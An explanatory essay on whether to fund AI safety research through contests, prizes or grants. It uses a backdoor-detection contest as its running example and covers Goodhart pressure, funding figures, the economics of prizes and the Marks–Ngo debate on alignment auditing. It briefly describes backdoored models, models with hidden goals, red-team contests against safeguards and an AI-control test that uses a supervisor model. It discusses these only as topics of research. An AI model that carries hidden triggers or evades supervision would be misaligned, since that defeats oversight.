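# Safety competitions or research grants: the disagreement over how to fund AI safety work

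## How contests and grants pay for safety research

AI safety researchers try to make sure that AI systems do what people intend, and that someone can notice and stop them when they do not. AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations pay for most of this work, usually in advance, by hiring researchers or giving money to researchers elsewhere whose plans look promising. They give out much less as rewards for finished results. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* calls money paid up front push funding and money paid after the fact pull funding. Funders and researchers disagree about how much safety work suits payment by results.

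### One problem, five ways to pay for it

Suppose a foundation has $500,000 to spend on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in AI models. A model with a backdoor might write sound code for months, then insert a security hole when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The foundation wants a method that finds such triggers without knowing the phrase beforehand.

The foundation could make a grant, which is money paid in advance to chosen people for a proposed piece of research. It invites proposals, and its staff and some outside reviewers read them and pick two university groups based on their plans and past work. If the research fails, the foundation loses its $500,000. The researchers lose some time, but they still draw a salary throughout.

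Choosing good projects to fund takes a lot of reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with AISI on their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty received funding, or roughly one applicant in thirteen.

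The foundation could instead do direct research, where the organisation that wants the result employs the researchers. For example, it might hire three engineers and have a manager assign them to work on backdoors. The foundation chooses the researchers through job interviews, pays them monthly, and bears the whole cost if the work fails. In exchange, the manager can drop a hopeless approach in February and start another in March without a new application.

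In practice grants and direct research overlap, because a large enough grant can create an employer. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. It is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites scientists and engineers to apply for jobs at the new organisation.

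Unlike a grant, a contest pays after the results are in. The organisers announce a task and a reward, and anyone qualified can enter. In a scored contest, every entry is scored in the same way and the best score wins. Our foundation would train a hundred models, plant backdoors in half of them, publish some for practice and keep the rest hidden. The team whose method sorts the hidden models most accurately would win the $500,000. The organisers wouldn't review proposals or CVs, but they would decide beforehand which backdoors to plant and how to score detections. The forty losing teams would receive nothing and cover their own expenses, including staff time and computing.

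According to Delaney, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a publicly downloadable model that they had backdoored. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is another scored contest, on a more mathematical problem.

Some valuable results cannot be scored numerically. A theory of why backdoors survive further training, for example, might be worth more than any detector. For work like that, the foundation could offer a judged prize. It would announce a question and a deadline, and a panel would read the entries and choose the winner. Entrants who fail would still cover their own costs, and the foundation would still pay only at the end, but it would again need experts with time to read. SafeBench, which rewarded new safety benchmarks, worked this way.

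Last, the foundation could wait and award a retrospective prize for finished work, with no task announced beforehand. In two years, for example, its staff might come across a good published backdoor detector and send the researchers a cheque. The researchers would have carried all the risk without knowing there was a prize to win.

*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes a small scheme that rewards existing research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms, who manages the fund, gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all. One person chose the recipients and deliberately passed over several of the subfield's most important thinkers in favour of people who were not yet well known. Because the payments were a surprise, they cannot have caused the work they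 rewarded. Harms hopes to make the awards large and regular enough that researchers start to aim for them, which would make them much more like a judged prize.

### Scores and what they stand for

In the backdoor contest, the foundation wants to find triggers that real attackers have planted, but it measures the share of its own test models that a method sorts correctly. That share is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. If the foundation later publishes its models and scoring rule for others to use, it has made a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems or methods. A leaderboard is a public ranking of entries or systems by their benchmark scores.

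Proxies tend to become worse measures once people are rewarded for raising them, an effect called Goodhart pressure after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a bus company pays drivers a bonus for running on time, a late driver can catch up by skipping a stop where passengers are waiting. The company's punctuality figures then improve, and they are accurate, but the service is worse. In the backdoor contest, a team might notice that the organisers' triggers were all rare English words and win with a method that finds only rare words.

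Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability, or a good score, as progress in safety, whether or not the people doing so believe it. For example, a newer model might score higher on a safety leaderboard mainly because its comprehension of the test questions has improved. Its maker would be safetywashing if it advertised the higher score as proof that the model is safer.

Adoption is the later use of a method or benchmark by people who neither made it nor were paid by the contest to use it. For example, an engineer at an AI company might run the winning detector on the company's models two years later. A follow-up paper by the winners does not count. Even adoption does not establish the counterfactual (what would have happened without the contest or grant), because the winning team might have published the same detector anyway.

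### How much money each kind moves

Contest prizes are small for the field. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for breaking the safeguards of leading AI models, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Research prizes can be far smaller. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for work on how AI systems treat one another, has a first prize of $20,000 and a deadline in May 2027.

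A single grant can exceed the total prize money of either contest. The Alignment Project's awards ran from £50,000 to £1 million each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *The Alignment Project*, and its researchers could also get computing credits and advice from AISI's alignment team. The fund started with just over £15 million. OpenAI then added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and several other funders joined a coalition that already included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By February 2026 the fund had about £27 million and 60 projects, or about £450,000 a project. The projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

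The UK government said in a press release of 20 February, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round was due to open in summer 2026. It seems not to have opened. By August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had closed applications and posted a notice on the fund's site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gives no reason. Irving and two members of the AISI team that ran the fund are among the founders of Resolution, which may be connected to the decision, but that is a guess.

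Philanthropic grants have grown much faster than government grants or prizes. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its grant to Resolution is more than five hundred times Gray Swan's prize money. This comparison slightly overstates the gap between grants and contests, because prize money doesn't include the unpaid hours of losing entrants.

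### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same pledge was worth about $38 billion at the company's February valuation. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' gifts of shares, and about half of its employees have joined the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching total up to $156 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

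Nobody knows how much of this money will reach safety research. Charities for global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it, donors may not keep their pledges, and the share price may fall. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that some of the money would likely go to AI safety, and a small part of it would be enough to change the field. One per cent of the founders' pledge would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

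Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time in early 2026, a rough estimate that rises to 70 or 90 if programme heads and advisers are included. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money depended on a tiny number of advisers. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving and was recruiting for it, wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a post stays empty the money usually sits in an account for another year.

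The writer Scott Alexander doubted this in a comment on the post. Alexander could name five established organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving should find grantmaking so hard if a simpler approach works for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder. That fund takes on temporary grantmakers who look around for a month or two and then move millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. Muehlhauser answered that some such organisations want to diversify their funders, that others are waiting for review, and that extra money for some would do good but fall short of the return Coefficient Giving requires. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff's time would probably go into strategy and into finding founders for projects that do not yet exist. The shortage looks real, but it depends partly on how high a return a funder requires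 and how much it wants to shape the work it funds.

Coefficient Giving has since simplified its grant process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety work. Staff time is still its main constraint.

Contests look attractive because a computed score does not require a grantmaker to assess each entrant. A donor could increase the prize money tenfold without hiring anyone. Delaney adds that a donor whose investments are growing fast does better, perhaps by a factor of more than two, to promise a prize and pay it later. A reader of the essay objected that this gain exists only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrants do, since they too would rather have the money now. Delayed payment would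 also suit Anthropic employees who cannot yet sell their shares. Most of the disagreement, however, is about whether a contest produces research as useful as a grant would have.

### The claims on each side

Supporters of contests claim that an open call finds able people whom grantmakers haven't heard of, and that comparing rival methods by a common score is cheaper than having experts review them. They also claim that a contest leaves behind a public benchmark that anyone can keep using after the prize money is spent.

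Critics respond that contests reward methods that are fitted to the score and may fail on anything else, and that contests draw effort away from questions nobody knows how to score. They also fear that companies and the public will mistake a high leaderboard rank for evidence that a system is safe.

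## The case for contests

Few supporters of contests want them for every kind of safety research. Delaney recommends a prize when a funder knows what result it wants but doesn't know how to get it or who is most likely to succeed. A backdoor detector fits this description because anyone can test it on a model whose trigger is already known. AI policy mostly doesn't fit, because judging a policy idea is harder than coming up with one.

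### What the teams know and the funder doesn't

If one research group were plainly the best in the world at finding backdoors, our foundation should give that group a grant. Contests become attractive when the winner is hard to predict. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives the example of the dome of Florence's cathedral. In 1418 the office in charge of the cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to build the dome. It received more than a dozen designs and deliberated for over a year before choosing one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. A committee choosing among experienced builders might never have considered him. Famous successes are weak evidence, though, because people retell them and forget the contests that produced nothing.

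Delaney adds that applicants know things about their work that they may find hard to convey credibly. Suppose a team has tried its idea on a dozen models, and it worked on ten. The team can say so in a grant proposal, but the foundation can't easily check, and weaker teams will describe their early results just as favorably. In a contest, no team has to convince anyone beforehand. A team that trusts its method will spend its own money to enter, while one with private doubts will stay away. Overconfident teams will enter too, but at their own expense.

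This argument covers only half of what a funder needs to know. *Innovation inducement prizes*, by Williams, reviews the economic theory, which mostly compares prizes with patents. An inventor with a patent earns more if the invention is more useful, so the government never has to estimate what it is worth. A prize sponsor has to estimate this in advance, and may know less about it than the inventors do. Our foundation can rely on the teams' knowledge of their own chances, but it has to judge for itself whether a backdoor detector is worth $1 million and whether some other result would be worth more.

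### Forty teams for the price of twenty

Suppose an attempt at the detector costs a team $50,000 and has a 5% chance of working, independent of the other teams' results. A $1 million grant budget pays for 20 teams. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one working detector is about 64%. If the foundation instead offers a $1 million prize, shared if several teams succeed, and 40 teams enter, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The foundation also pays less on average, about $870,000, because it keeps its money when every team fails.

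The teams do much worse, since 40 of them share an average payout of $870,000, and each can expect about $22,000 for work that costs $50,000. If they cared only about money, just one would enter. With a 5% chance of winning $1 million, a lone entrant would break even on average, but a second entrant would cause both to lose money on average. To attract 40 teams with money alone, the foundation would have to offer a prize of about $2.3 million. Its average payout would then be $2 million, the same as the cost of 40 grants.

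The contest is therefore a bargain only if something else makes up the missing $28,000 for each team. Reputation, learning or enjoyment might be enough. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions*, a guide for organisers, many people will enter only if taking part is worthwhile even for those who don't win. Often a salary or stipend will fill the gap. A doctoral student who spends a term on the contest, for example, is living on a stipend that somebody's grant probably pays for. Some supporters suggest that investors could back promising teams in return for a share of the winnings, but an investor would refuse the average team here because it loses money.

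Contests look better when teams have private information about their chances. Suppose half of the teams have a good idea with a 10% chance of working, the other half have no chance, and only the teams know which kind they are. Twenty grants given out at random still produce a detector about 64% of the time. With a $1 million prize, the hopeless teams don't enter, and 16 of the good ones can enter before the expected winnings drop below $50,000. The chance of success is then 81%, and no team expects to lose money. This example favors contests, since teams misjudge their own chances and a competent grant reviewer does better than random. But it suggests that the financial advantage of a contest comes mainly from screening out hopeless teams, and less from attracting many entrants.

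All these figures assume that the teams fail for different reasons. If 40 entrants try only ten different methods between them, and teams with the same method succeed or fail together, the chance of success drops to 40%. A grantmaker could avoid this by choosing 20 teams with 20 different methods. Delaney acknowledges that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results and failed attempts, so rivals repeat each other's work. To counter this, Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish their findings.

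### Whether more rivals produce a better winner

The calculation also assumes that a team tries as hard against 39 rivals as it would alone. Many economists have doubted this, and in some of their models the ideal number of competitors is two. The best test comes from Boudreau and colleagues, who obtained seven years of records from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests.

TopCoder split the hundreds of programmers in each contest into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, software scored the programs, and the programmers competed for rank mainly within their own room. Some people signed up but didn't appear, so the rooms varied in size, nearly always between 15 and 20 competitors, for reasons unrelated to the problems. The researchers could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem. They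 had 645 problems and 9,661 pairings of a room with a problem, and they adjusted for the skill of the people in each room.

Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about five points, from a typical average of 283. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as a loss of effort by people who saw their chances of winning shrink. The best score in the room fell by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. More competitors meant more chances that somebody would do exceptionally well, which roughly offset the effect of reduced effort on the best score.

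The result depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single area of knowledge and had a standard method of solution. On those, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. Other problems combined several areas. One required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics to calculate the probability that basketball players would reach a good shooting position and score. On such problems, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. That gain is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

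Much of safety research resembles the second kind of problem because nobody knows which approach will work, which favours open entry. In the detector example, the 40-team contest stays ahead of the grants unless the extra rivals cut each team's chance of success from 5% to about 2.5%. But long odds could matter far more to a safety team deciding whether to commit six months and a computing budget than to a programmer with 75 minutes, who can only decide how hard to concentrate. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because they could not observe anyone choosing how much time or money to invest.

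### What a medal is worth

Supporters expect contests to attract people through publicity as well as money. Delaney argues that a prize that greatly boosts reputation attracts more effort than its cash value would justify, and suggests choosing enjoyable problems and getting famous people to endorse them. TopCoder's experience fits this. Only about a third of its algorithm contests paid cash, and its executives noticed little difference in performance between those and the rest. Competitors cared about their public ratings, and companies such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get one.

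Stronger evidence comes from Victorian farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual shows where engineers tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines, and announced most of its prizes a year ahead. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 and matched them with British patents. The average prize was only about a third of a winning machine's sale price, but winners could advertise the Society's approval, and a typical show drew about 100,000 visitors.

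The effect of such prizes is hard to measure because a society will tend to offer them in areas where inventors are already busy. A fixed timetable removes this problem for the years 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes over three years: machines for tilling and draining land, then for cultivating and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Each category's turn came regardless of how active inventors were in that area at the time.

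During the rotation, each extra medal offered was associated with about 8% more patents in its category that year, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues separately counted the patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that the inventions had some value. An extra medal was associated with 18% more of these patents, although the estimate weakened once they accounted for the cash prizes offered at the same time.

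Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined whether the prizes had only moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. They followed people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no sign that these inventors switched categories to chase prizes. Even inventors who never entered the contests patented more in the categories with medals. In their 2011 working paper, they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase. In the published version (2012), they made the softer claim that it could explain only part of the increase.

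There are other reasons for caution. Over the whole century, the researchers found no detectable effect of prizes on patents, only on the number of entries. The Society announced 16 gold medals in all the years with surviving prize lists, so the estimates for gold medals during the rotation are based on very few cases. Brunt and colleagues also note that some inventors may have held back a patent until their category's turn came, or patented mainly to stop rivals from copying what they saw at the show.

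Plough makers who won medals sold more ploughs. Most safety researchers have nothing to sell, so the nearest equivalent for them is a better job or an easier next grant. Still, the study makes it plausible that a respected body can steer technical work cheaply by awarding honours for it. That would favour judged prizes, and perhaps retrospective ones, as much as scored contests.

### How much outside money a prize attracts

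The most impressive figures in favour of contests come from XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology competitions. In 2004 it awarded $10 million for the first private spacecraft able to carry three people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. According to Invest in Results' *Prototypes*, the competing teams together spent $100 million. Anousheh Ansari of XPRIZE said in Marketplace's *To solve big problems sometimes you need a contest* that the winning team alone had $30 million from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, wrote that teams competing for a well-designed prize traditionally spend 10 to 40 times the purse, and he wanted a tenth of all philanthropic giving and research grants to be awarded as prizes.

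XPRIZE used to claim an impact of 33 times every dollar invested. Its *We're in the Business of Breakthroughs*, which presents its 2025 results, gives a ratio of 60, and its *Return on The Impossible* (2026) gives 62. These ratios count "social and economic impact", which XPRIZE puts at $32 billion in 2026, and not what teams spent trying to win.

XPRIZE separately reports the capital competing teams received, which rose from $7.6 billion in the 2025 figures to $12.83 billion in 2026. Dividing total impact by the headline ratio suggests that donors had given a little over $500 million by each date. The capital figure therefore grew by about $5 billion in a year with almost no new prize money. Either XPRIZE changed how it counts, or much of the capital reached companies long after they had entered a contest, when investors had many other reasons to back them.

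*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a 2022 review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a more cautious best guess that large prizes attract 2 to 10 times their cash value in private capital. The published claims it found ranged from 2 to 50 times, but Rethink Priorities had not vetted them.

Even the lower figures do not show that the prizes caused the spending. Allen might have paid for a spacecraft anyway, and a company with a promising technology can raise money without entering a contest. Williams says the fundamental problem in evaluating any prize is estimating what would have happened without it. For prizes that set a target in advance, the reviewers at Rethink Priorities found only one study that established a causal effect on innovation, the one about farm machinery.

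The ratios would probably be lower in AI safety. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Jason Crusan, who had used prizes at NASA, said that prizes work best when they can draw on demand from private customers. People will buy flights to space, and companies may buy tools that protect AI systems from attack, but there are few customers for a theory of why models deceive. Also, if a contest persuades 40 teams of existing safety researchers to spend $2 million worth of their own time, the funder gets a bargain, but the field has only moved that work from one question to another.

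### Paying for results, and paying for use

Challenge Works (2026), a British organiser of prizes, recommends them partly because they pay only for results. This is true of prizes with a fixed target. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted its customers' tastes 10% more accurately than its own, and would have kept the money if nobody had succeeded. But a contest that rewards the best entry by a certain date usually pays out however poor that entry is. A funder who wants to pay only for results therefore has to set a minimum standard in advance.

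Delaney sees two further advantages in paying later. By the time a prize is due, advanced AI may be able to do much of the judging, which would save the time of experts, who are scarce now. A prize with clear criteria and independent judges might also suit researchers who worry about how taking money from employees of AI companies would look.

Most prizes pay for a demonstration, but a working prototype may never be used. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for a highly efficient refrigerator and tied most of the money to sales. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but had to sell 250,000 refrigerators by 1997 to collect. It sold fewer and, according to Williams, never received the prize. The contest failed to put efficient refrigerators into many kitchens, but the sponsors did not pay for a product that too few people wanted.

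An advance market commitment applies the same idea to a whole market. Sponsors contract to top up the price of a product that does not exist yet or is in short supply. In Williams's example, a poor country pays $1 for a course of vaccine and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of purchases. The manufacturer earns nothing unless the vaccine meets the technical specification and countries want it. In return for the subsidy, it agrees to keep the price low afterwards or to let others make the vaccine.

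Several governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first advance market commitment in 2009, with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, and four suppliers made offers. It is an encouraging precedent for manufacturing but weaker evidence about research. Rethink Priorities notes that a vaccine already existed, so the scheme mainly paid companies to build more capacity. The organisation found no case in which anyone had used an advance market commitment to bring about new research. By one estimate, the pneumococcal scheme cost $4,722 per child saved, which is high compared with other vaccine programmes.

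Delaney proposes a commitment of this kind for AI hardware. Some researchers want to fit data centres with devices that let the chips run existing AI models but not train new ones, so that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement to stop training. A funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that met a specification. Delaney considers this the most promising area for prizes, because engineers can specify in detail what the devices must do.

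### One test for everybody

Researchers who invent a new backdoor detector usually choose the models on which to test it. If two papers each report that their method catches 90% of backdoors, a reader can't tell which method is better, because one team may have picked easier backdoors. A scored contest removes that doubt by giving every entry the same test. Once the organisers have built the test, each additional entry costs them almost nothing to score.

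But building a good test can be expensive. The Royal Agricultural Society was spending about £2,000 a year on its trials by 1878, while its cash prizes averaged only about £150 a show over the century. The expense was one of the main reasons it later held fewer contests. Testing software costs less than testing steam ploughs, but somebody still has to make sure the planted backdoors resemble those a real attacker would plant.

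A safety test remains useful after the contest that rewarded it is over. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that machine-learning researchers tend to work on what they can measure, so a good measure of safety will attract work that no grantmaker has to commission. It therefore offered prizes for safety tests in its SafeBench contest. One winner, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises for AI models. According to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the center's newsletter announcing the awards, Anthropic and the American and British government AI safety institutes had already used Cybench to evaluate leading models. The award cannot have caused this earlier use, but the use shows that a public test can spread quickly among the people who need one.

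Delaney wants a similar test for AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor, which would have to catch a stronger model that the organisers had trained to misbehave. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum amount of computation. Anyone could rerun the test on a new supervisor years later.

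### A billion dollars for alignment

The most ambitious proposal is a single prize of as much as $1 billion for solving important open questions in alignment. A researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on the idea in 2022 and mildly favoured it, provided that someone did it especially well. The hope was that the prize would attract brilliant mathematicians and computer scientists who had never worked on AI safety. If a tiny share of researchers produce most of the valuable insights, attracting a few of them could be worth a great deal.

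The researcher estimated what an hour of this attention would cost by comparison with the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems since 2000. The researcher guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, and so assumed seven million hours for all seven. An alignment prize that did reasonably well might attract a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour. But the researcher doubted that a $100 million prize would attract much less work than a $1 billion one. If it attracted the same number of hours, it would cost about $570 an hour.

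These numbers are little more than guesses, as the researcher admitted, and much of the Millennium Prizes' appeal comes from their prestige among mathematicians. The calculation also counts all the prize money as spent. If nobody solved the problem, the funder would pay only for running the contest, although the researcher worried that an unclaimed prize would damage the field's reputation. The cost per hour would hardly matter if somebody solved a problem that was really worth $1 billion.

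The main obstacle was finding a problem that was important and hard, that outsiders could understand, and whose solution judges could recognise. One candidate at the time was to work out what every part of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system, was doing. Alignment researchers did not agree in 2022 on which questions mattered most, and the researcher leaned towards several smaller problems instead of one big one. Delaney is still pessimistic about describing a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. A panel of safety researchers could decide instead, with a very high bar for paying out, but Delaney expects progress in many small steps and doubts that one big prize at the end is the best way to reward them.

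## The case for grants and direct research

Supporters of grants think that nobody knows how to score answers to many of the most important questions in AI safety. A funder that cannot describe a solution to alignment may still recognise people who could make progress on it, and can hire them or pay them for two years to work on these questions.

### Why funders say they give grants

In February 2026 OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it had contributed to the Alignment Project to support conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. A breakthrough could change which alignment methods are useful, so OpenAI thought somebody should work on approaches that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. It also wanted this work to be "uncorrelated", so that one mistaken assumption would not undermine all of it. Mia Glaese,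 OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in the UK government's press release that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar reason for setting up the fund, saying that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. A contest has to test entries on models that already exist.

Neither organisation compared grants with contests. OpenAI also had a practical reason to choose grants, because AISI had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and OpenAI's money could pay for more projects without a new selection process.

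OpenAI also argued for direct research on the grounds that some alignment work requires access to a company's most advanced models and a great deal of computing, which independent researchers rarely have. The need for secrecy can also rule out a contest. For example, a company can't invite strangers online to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Delaney, who generally likes prizes, agrees that public prizes are poorly suited to sensitive subjects.

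The most direct argument against prizes for alignment comes from *Progress and prizes in AI alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from around 2017. One commenter said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research organisation, had wanted to run a prize fund for years. But the most important advances at the time involved turning informal ideas into rough mathematical definitions, and judges would have had to decide whether a definition captured the idea. Outsiders would also have struggled to understand what MIRI was looking for. The commenter thought that benchmarks were easier to design in areas where researchers had already made technical progress, so prizes might neglect the most important work. Another commenter concluded that prizes were probably a bad idea until someone had clear, measurable targets.

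A third person in the discussion proposed a target. Entrants would build an AI that could take over a complex video game world but still tended to do good there, in the opinion of human judges. This copies the XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which turned a vague hope into a specific task. But reaching the edge of space was part of what the XPRIZE's funders wanted, whereas an AI that behaves well in a game may not behave well anywhere else.

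### Whether a number can guide alignment research

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025), who works at Anthropic, complained that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding, while people who make AI systems run faster can measure the speed. Marks proposed a comparable number for alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers would plant a problem in a model, give an automated auditor various tools, and record how often it found the problem. A tool that raised the success rate would count as progress.

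The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He argued that great scientific advances change people's ideas of what is worth measuring. Before Darwin, for example, nobody could have listed the biological puzzles that the theory of evolution would solve. Ngo accepted that people who know exactly what they want to measure can do useful engineering, but he thought alignment lacked the scientific foundation for it. He therefore advised junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of working on other people's proxies.

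Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but thought this one could become good. Solving a problem nobody else can solve is a convincing way to show that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they built a far more powerful bomb. Marks added that a researcher can often design a suitable problem after having the insight. This order would suit a retrospective prize better than a contest, which has to announce its task first.

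Ngo and Marks were not discussing prizes, but a bad metric is likely to do more damage when people's income depends on it. Ngo's examples are most persuasive for rare, revolutionary discoveries. A better backdoor detector is a more modest goal, so his argument gives funders little reason to avoid a contest for one.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, liked the proposal but worried that a high score might go to a method that would fail on the most dangerous future systems. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so an auditor can often expose those aims just by provoking the models into misbehaving. Greenblatt did not expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. Marks shared some of this concern and wanted to add tests on flaws that had arisen naturally in released models, such as a tendency to flatter users.

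Good tests also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that building one model with a hidden goal had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though a similar model might now take 1.5 to 3 months. Fabien Roger, commenting on the proposal, thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building such models. So somebody has to do substantial research, probably on a salary or a grant, before anyone can hold a contest of this kind.

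### Work with a measured and an unmeasured part

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work. They gave the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, because the tests don't measure those.

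In their model, a worker divides attention between tasks and finds an hour on one as tiring as an hour on another. The worker enjoys some amount of work and will do that much for a fixed wage, on whichever tasks the employer wants. But if the employer adds a bonus for the task it can measure, the worker has a reason to spend every hour on that task.

Suppose a team has one unit of effort to divide between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u. In the backdoor contest, m is the effort spent raising accuracy on the organisers' hidden models, and u is the effort spent checking whether the detector works on kinds of trigger the organisers didn't plant. The prize depends only on that accuracy, so a team that cares only about winning sets m to 1 and u to 0.

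How much this matters depends on how the two parts combine. If the value of the work is √m + √u, each part is useful alone but has diminishing returns. The contest then yields √1 + √0 = 1, while an even split yields √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The foundation loses some value but still gets a detector that can find familiar triggers.

If the value is instead 2√(mu), each part is worthless without the other. The contest yields 2√(1 × 0) = 0, while an even split yields 2√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. This formula might describe a detector that a company relies on for protection against a skilled attacker. The attacker would look for a kind of trigger that the developers never checked, so high accuracy on familiar triggers would give no protection.

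A contest might still attract more effort than a grant. In the additive case, doubling the total effort would be enough to match the grant, because √2 is also about 1.41. In the multiplicative case, a team could work a hundred times as hard and still produce nothing of value if it ignored the unmeasured part of the work. A funder therefore has to ask whether the work would still be useful without that part.

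Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If the work is worthless without its unmeasured part, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder chasing the bonus might neglect details and stop giving helpful advice. Even when the values of the two parts simply add up, a fixed wage is the best contract for an employee, provided that a mix of both parts is worth more than the most that either could yield alone.

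The model also supports direct research. Studies of electronics companies found that they tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Similarly, a safety manager can ask a salaried researcher to spend a month trying to break a recently built detector, an instruction that nobody in a contest can give.

The argument relies on people doing unmeasured work without extra pay. That seems plausible for researchers who care about AI safety, but in a contest they might also check their detectors more thoroughly than the rules require, and the contest would then do less harm than the model predicts. Someone who cares only about money, though, might do very little on a fixed grant.

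Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that the first job can carry strong incentives without drawing attention away from the second. Our foundation could hold a contest for accuracy and pay a separate group in advance to attack the winning detectors. This works for detectors because the two tasks are easy to separate. Separating the tasks would be much harder for a theory of why backdoors survive training, where the same person has to decide what to measure and work out what the results mean.

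### Why a winner is usually worse than its score

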